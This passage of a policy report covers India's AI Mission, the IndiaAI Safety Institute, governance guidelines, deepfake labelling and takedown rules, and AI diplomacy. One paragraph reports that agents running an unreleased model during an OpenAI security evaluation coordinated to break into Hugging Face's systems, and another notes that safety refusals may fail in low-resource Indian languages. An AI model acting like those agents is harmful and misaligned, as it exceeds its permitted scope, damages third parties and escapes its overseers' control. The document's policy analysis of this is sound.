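The Mission's clearest link to the standard is through three projects in which TEC is a partner. One of them is IIIT Delhi's work on tools for assessing fairness, which will probably draw on the standard. But the standard is voluntary, so it does not by itself require teams building Mission-funded models to pass an assessment. Making an assessment a condition of the final grant payment would be an easy way for the Mission to use its own safety work.

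### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

A national safety institute was already under discussion in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued that one would give the pillar expertise and institutional backing. It expected companies to support an institute, because a country that can test AI has less need for burdensome regulation.

In December 2024, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the AI safety institute would be an adviser or a regulator. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied with a long account of the Mission that did not answer the question. Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the same day he opened the call for foundation models.

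The government describes the Institute's design as hub-and-spoke. The Mission hosts the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies form the spokes by taking on projects under the pillar, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. In May 2025, IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners and later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would divide work among the cells according to their strengths.

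The call gave the Institute four tasks:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and ways of measuring risk
- frameworks and guidelines for AI governance
- training and public awareness
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

This list does not explicitly include testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) before their release, or any power to demand access to a model.

Official accounts of the Institute's status conflict. The 2025 call described it as established, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, wrote in March 2026 that the Institute was working with academia, startups, industry and government. But in October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that the pillar would take on more projects after the Institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).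 This suggests that 20 months after the announcement, the Institute was a programme within the Mission with no legal form of its own.

It has no separate line in the Mission's budget either. As of late 2026, it is unclear which partners it has chosen, how many people work for it, what it has published or whether it has tested any frontier model.

Vaishnaw describes the Institute as a virtual network of institutions. India's AI researchers are spread across many universities, and a network can work with them without hiring them away. It is also cheap, and it can give work on a particular language or industry to the people who know it best. The 13 projects already work in much the same way.

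The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes the purpose of such institutes as testing AI models for risk and developing the science of measuring it. It warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for developing countries. Its headline implies that the institute Vaishnaw announced in 2025 does not yet exist.

Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, make a similar point more gently. They consider India's guidelines good but think the country still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the final AI Governance Guidelines.

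The UK AI Security Institute, an example of what the critics have in mind, is part of a government department and has its own technical staff. Leading developers let it test some of their models before release. Like the Indian institute, it has no legal power to demand this access, so it depends on developers trusting it with their secrets.

A network could also do this kind of work, but only with a strong hub. A developer willing to share an unreleased model will want to sign one agreement with one body that has secure computers and permanent staff, and is unlikely to negotiate with a dozen university cells. The critics are right about what is missing, but India could add it without giving up the network.

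The shortage of Indian benchmarks makes the need clearer. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Benchmarks are among the first items in the Institute's mandate. IIT Jodhpur is working on two of the pillar's projects.

### Has the pillar chosen the right risks?

Judging by their titles, four of the 13 projects deal mainly with bias or fairness and three with deepfakes. Anvil, a penetration testing project, comes closest to addressing the risks of advanced models. Penetration testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, for example by tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. Saakshya uses AI agents to detect deepfakes, but no title mentions the risks from agents that carry out tasks on their own or the danger of losing control of them.

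The government has a reasonable case for this choice. IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that most Indian AI work is on applications for ordinary people, while calls to pause AI are mainly about frontier models (Rediff, *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls*, 2026). Analysts who spoke to CNA thought that wider use of AI, and its consequences, were a more immediate concern for India (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

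Some of this work will also not get done unless India pays for it. In *AI agents raise safety concerns* (Business Standard, 2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured said that tests of foreign models should cover Indian languages, regional accents, caste and religion. A laboratory in London or San Francisco has little reason to check how a hiring tool treats surnames associated with particular castes.

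The counterargument is that India can be harmed by models it did not build. Prashant Mali, a lawyer quoted in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026), says that India may not be building frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one". Chatterjee argues that Indians still think AI safety is about scams, deepfakes and lost jobs, while the debate elsewhere has moved on to agents that act without permission.

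The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research, is strong evidence for this view. According to Ravindran and Joshi, about 1,200 agents running an unreleased model exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a security evaluation at OpenAI, and some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems in about five days. Hugging Face then had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

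Someone else was running the model that attacked Hugging Face. An Indian bank or government database could be attacked in the same way, so India has reason to address this risk itself, even though it mostly uses other countries' models. That reliance is a reason not to copy everything that foreign institutes do, since much of their research is public and India can use it without paying for it again.

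People who disagree about AI regulation mostly agree that AI systems should be tested. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, opposes a blanket AI law because it would burden startups that only use foreign models. But Mangalwedhe told Business Standard that India's immediate need is the ability to test AI systems independently, rather than another set of principles.

Testing in Indian languages would serve both sides of the argument. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English might help when asked in Bhojpuri or Santali. Indian researchers are best placed to find such failures, and developers everywhere would want to know about them. This testing would be a good first project for the Institute's cells and would give frontier developers a reason to work with the hub.

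The Mission could fund a larger pillar from the money it has left unspent. Ten times the pillar's present budget would be about ₹205 crore, or 2% of the Mission's outlay. It would make sense to set up the hub first, because spending more on short university projects would still leave India without a permanent team to test models.

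## How the Mission relates to India's AI rules and diplomacy

The IndiaAI Mission spends money but has no power to regulate. MeitY writes the rules, mostly under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 79 of that act gives intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post, as long as they follow MeitY's due-diligence rules. MeitY can therefore change what platforms must do by amending those rules, without a new act of Parliament.

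Officials in the same ministry promote Indian AI and decide how far to restrict it. Their position has changed several times since 2023.

### A promised law and a withdrawn advisory

In spring 2023, Sridhar Vembu, then head of the software company Zoho, wrote to the government asking it to regulate AI immediately. A few days later, on 5 April, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had no plans for a law, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. In his written reply, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*, he accepted that AI raised ethical concerns but relied on NITI Aayog's papers and best practice.

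MeitY was planning a Digital India Act to replace the 2000 law. Its slides for public meetings, *Proposed Digital India Act*, included the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems", with quality testing and algorithmic accountability. They also listed new user rights, including rights against discrimination and automated decision-making. Indian Broadcasting World's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, promised a draft bill by the first week of June. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) noted that no draft had circulated. By December 2025 the act had stalled, according to Singh's *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025).

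The government's one attempt at direct control of AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024, six days before the Cabinet approved the Mission, MeitY sent platforms an advisory telling them to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a public row over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about the prime minister. Startups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March, MeitY replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still told platforms to warn users that such models could be unreliable.

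*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) attributes these reversals to disagreement inside the government. An anonymous official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. The official had a reason to distance the ministry from an embarrassment, but other interviews also pointed to a split. An official involved in AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks.

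It was never clear whether platforms had to obey the 2024 advisory. MeitY has since tried to settle that question for future advisories through draft rules, described in AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Platforms that ignored an advisory could lose their safe harbour, and MeitY would have to issue each advisory in writing and state its legal basis. The rules were still a draft in July 2026. If MeitY adopts them, it could bring back something like the permission rule and enforce it much more strongly.

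### The AI Governance Guidelines

A subcommittee set up by the Principal Scientific Adviser's advisory group wrote the first version of the guidelines, which MeitY published in January 2025. The subcommittee proposed eight principles, a committee to coordinate ministries, a technical secretariat, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments from industry. It also wanted a group to suggest measures for the Digital India Act, so it still thought a new law might come. MeitY extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report* (2025).

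After receiving more than 2,500 responses, MeitY appointed a new drafting committee under Ravindran, which produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It preferred to enforce existing laws and amend them where they fell short. It also replaced the proposed secretariat with a committee of experts and gave the IndiaAI Safety Institute much of the technical work, including testing AI systems for risks.

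The committee adapted its seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank:

- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

These differ from the seven NITI Aayog principles behind the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Privacy is no longer a separate principle, and "innovation over restraint" is new. The committee says responsible innovation should come before caution "all other things being equal". This resolves few disputes about AI rules, because most of them arise when other things are not equal.

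The guidelines are more useful on specific gaps in the law. India bans tests that reveal a foetus's sex, to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the committee wants that ban reviewed because AI could detect sex from a radiology image. The committee also doubts that safe harbour covers many generative AI systems, because section 79 protects companies that pass on other people's content unchanged, and a chatbot generates its own. In mid-2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told an MP that coverage depended on the service and what the system did, which doesn't settle whether an Indian chatbot company is liable for its model's answers.

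For most other risks, the committee relies on voluntary measures. Companies would publish transparency reports and could report incidents to a national database without fear of penalties. The committee says regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which in effect rejects the first March 2024 advisory. It lists loss of control among AI's main risks and recommends human oversight at critical points. Where systems act too fast for people to intervene, as in algorithmic trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers.

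Enforcement would stay with each industry's regulator, and finance shows that this can work. In June 2026 the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from frontier AI (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The RBI also published draft principles for managing model risks, including those from models that banks buy from others. But the RBI is an unusually strong regulator, and nobody has comparable authority over software that screens job applicants, for example.

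### Who sits on the new bodies

The committee wanted a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy. In April 2026 MeitY instead set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), chaired by Vaishnaw with Prasada as vice-chair. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026) lists its ten members, including the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

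The proposed group would have included the telecom and competition regulators, the Data Protection Board and bodies such as the RBI. None of them is a member of the AIGEG, and neither are the home and foreign ministries. Leaving out the regulators is a strange choice for a system that depends on industry regulators to enforce the law. Putting the IT minister in charge gives the AIGEG more political weight, but the minister responsible for promoting AI then also leads the search for gaps in its regulation.

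As the word "Economic" in its name suggests, the group will also assess AI's effects on employment in advance and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The "defer" category could restrain AI use in practice if ministries follow it when they buy AI systems. Days later, the government appointed the expert committee that will advise the group, with members from universities, the technology industry and digital policy, as News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported.

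### The techno-legal approach and the labelling rules

In a techno-legal system, engineers build a legal requirement into the technology, so that compliance does not depend only on people choosing to obey the law. The guidelines' example is a data-sharing system from Indian finance, in which a digital token records what a person has agreed to share. A similar system could control which personal data developers use to train an AI model. The committee concedes that this would do little about how people use the model afterwards.

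India's rules on synthetic media are the clearest test of the approach so far. MeitY issued them on 10 February 2026 as an amendment to its rules for intermediaries, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio, images and video created or altered by computer so that a person or event looks real. They do not cover AI-written text or routine editing such as colour correction or noise reduction.

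Services that generate such material must label it prominently, using a spoken notice at the start for audio. As far as technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier, so that others can trace the file to the tool that made it. Social networks with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and add a label if it is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled material can lose its safe harbour.

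The same amendment sharply shortened the deadlines for removing content, including content that has nothing to do with AI.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court or government order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint seeking removal of other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
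| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Critics doubt that platforms can check uploads reliably, because deepfake detectors often make mistakes. A false "AI-generated" label on a genuine video of police violence would help the police deny the violence. Metadata is also unreliable because a screenshot or a new recording usually removes it. MeitY's committee had warned three months earlier that malicious users could get round watermarks and that tracing content could threaten privacy. It wanted experts to develop standards and test them rigorously. MeitY issued binding rules before it had set up the group meant to review the subject.

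Free-speech groups worry more about the three-hour deadline. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that it leaves no time for meaningful human review and will push platforms into automated removal. The incentives support this prediction, because a platform risks its legal protection if it leaves a post up after an order but little more than a user complaint if it removes a lawful one. Three hours is also too short for most people to challenge an order before the post disappears.

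Officials answer that a fake can reach millions of people well within 36 hours and that large platforms have the technology to act faster. After companies objected, MeitY also dropped a requirement in the October 2025 draft that labels fill at least a tenth of an image or of a clip's opening. The case for fast removal is very strong for intimate images, because every hour adds to the harm and there is rarely a public interest in keeping the post up. The case is much weaker for political speech, and MeitY could have kept a longer deadline for disputed political posts.

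Another objection is that technical tools are replacing enforceable rights. The Digital India Act slides promised people rights against automated decisions and discrimination. Three years later, people have labels and faster takedowns, neither of which helps someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

Victims of deepfakes still go to court. On 5 August 2026, nearly six months after the rules took effect, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, and asked why they had no effective process for clearly abusive material, Nadkarni wrote in a later column. Gadkari could afford to sue, but the rules will have to work without a judge to help people who can't.

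### The turn towards an AI law

In 2024 there was little demand for a comprehensive AI law. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted one, and most of their civil society contacts agreed for the time being. In December 2024, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was "open to the idea" but needed a lot of consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). In December 2025 the government again told Parliament that a single law was unnecessary at that stage.

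In June 2026, Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because AI had made the world "very different" from that of 2000. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, pointed out that this reversed both MeitY's position and the minister's own 2023 answer. On 9 July, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (IANS, 2026) reports that safety was to be its most important subject and that the minister spoke at length about deepfakes. Vaishnaw also said that a law alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling its risks. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026)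 reports a related plan to approve a list of companies that could bid for central and state government AI projects. Safety conditions for that list could apply to many of the Mission's model builders sooner than a law would.

By 23 October, the promised timing had changed to "coming weeks", with no date, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, when MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The article also linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

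This is a fair reason for a short delay, because a paper mainly about deepfakes would look out of date if the greater danger now comes from models that can attack computer systems. But a consultation paper is only a set of questions, and MeitY could include some about these dangers. Advanced models will keep developing, so MeitY could use the same excuse next year.

### Summits and access to American technology

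India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group formed in 2020. In November 2023 India signed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, which warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. India signed its closing statement, while the United States and Britain did not.

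The Mission now hosts such meetings for the government. At the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI's members agreed to combine their work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The far larger AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, supported its declaration.

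That breadth was possible partly because the declaration is voluntary. Safety was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and wider access to computing. This wide agenda suits India, which mostly uses models developed elsewhere, but it left less room for the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Leading American developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam also promised to share aggregated data on AI use and to improve testing in more languages. The work on testing could help the Safety Institute if developers share their methods.

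India and the United States have made several technology agreements since 2023, but none is known to guarantee India a fixed supply of GPUs or access to the most advanced American models. The two governments launched iCET, an initiative on critical and emerging technology, in January 2023. Its best-known semiconductor project was a planned factory for specialised chips, not the GPUs that AI developers need. In February 2025 they launched its successor, TRUST, and promised a joint plan for AI infrastructure. That May, Washington dropped planned caps on chip exports to India and many other countries. In a February 2026 trade framework, the two governments said they expected GPU sales to India to increase.
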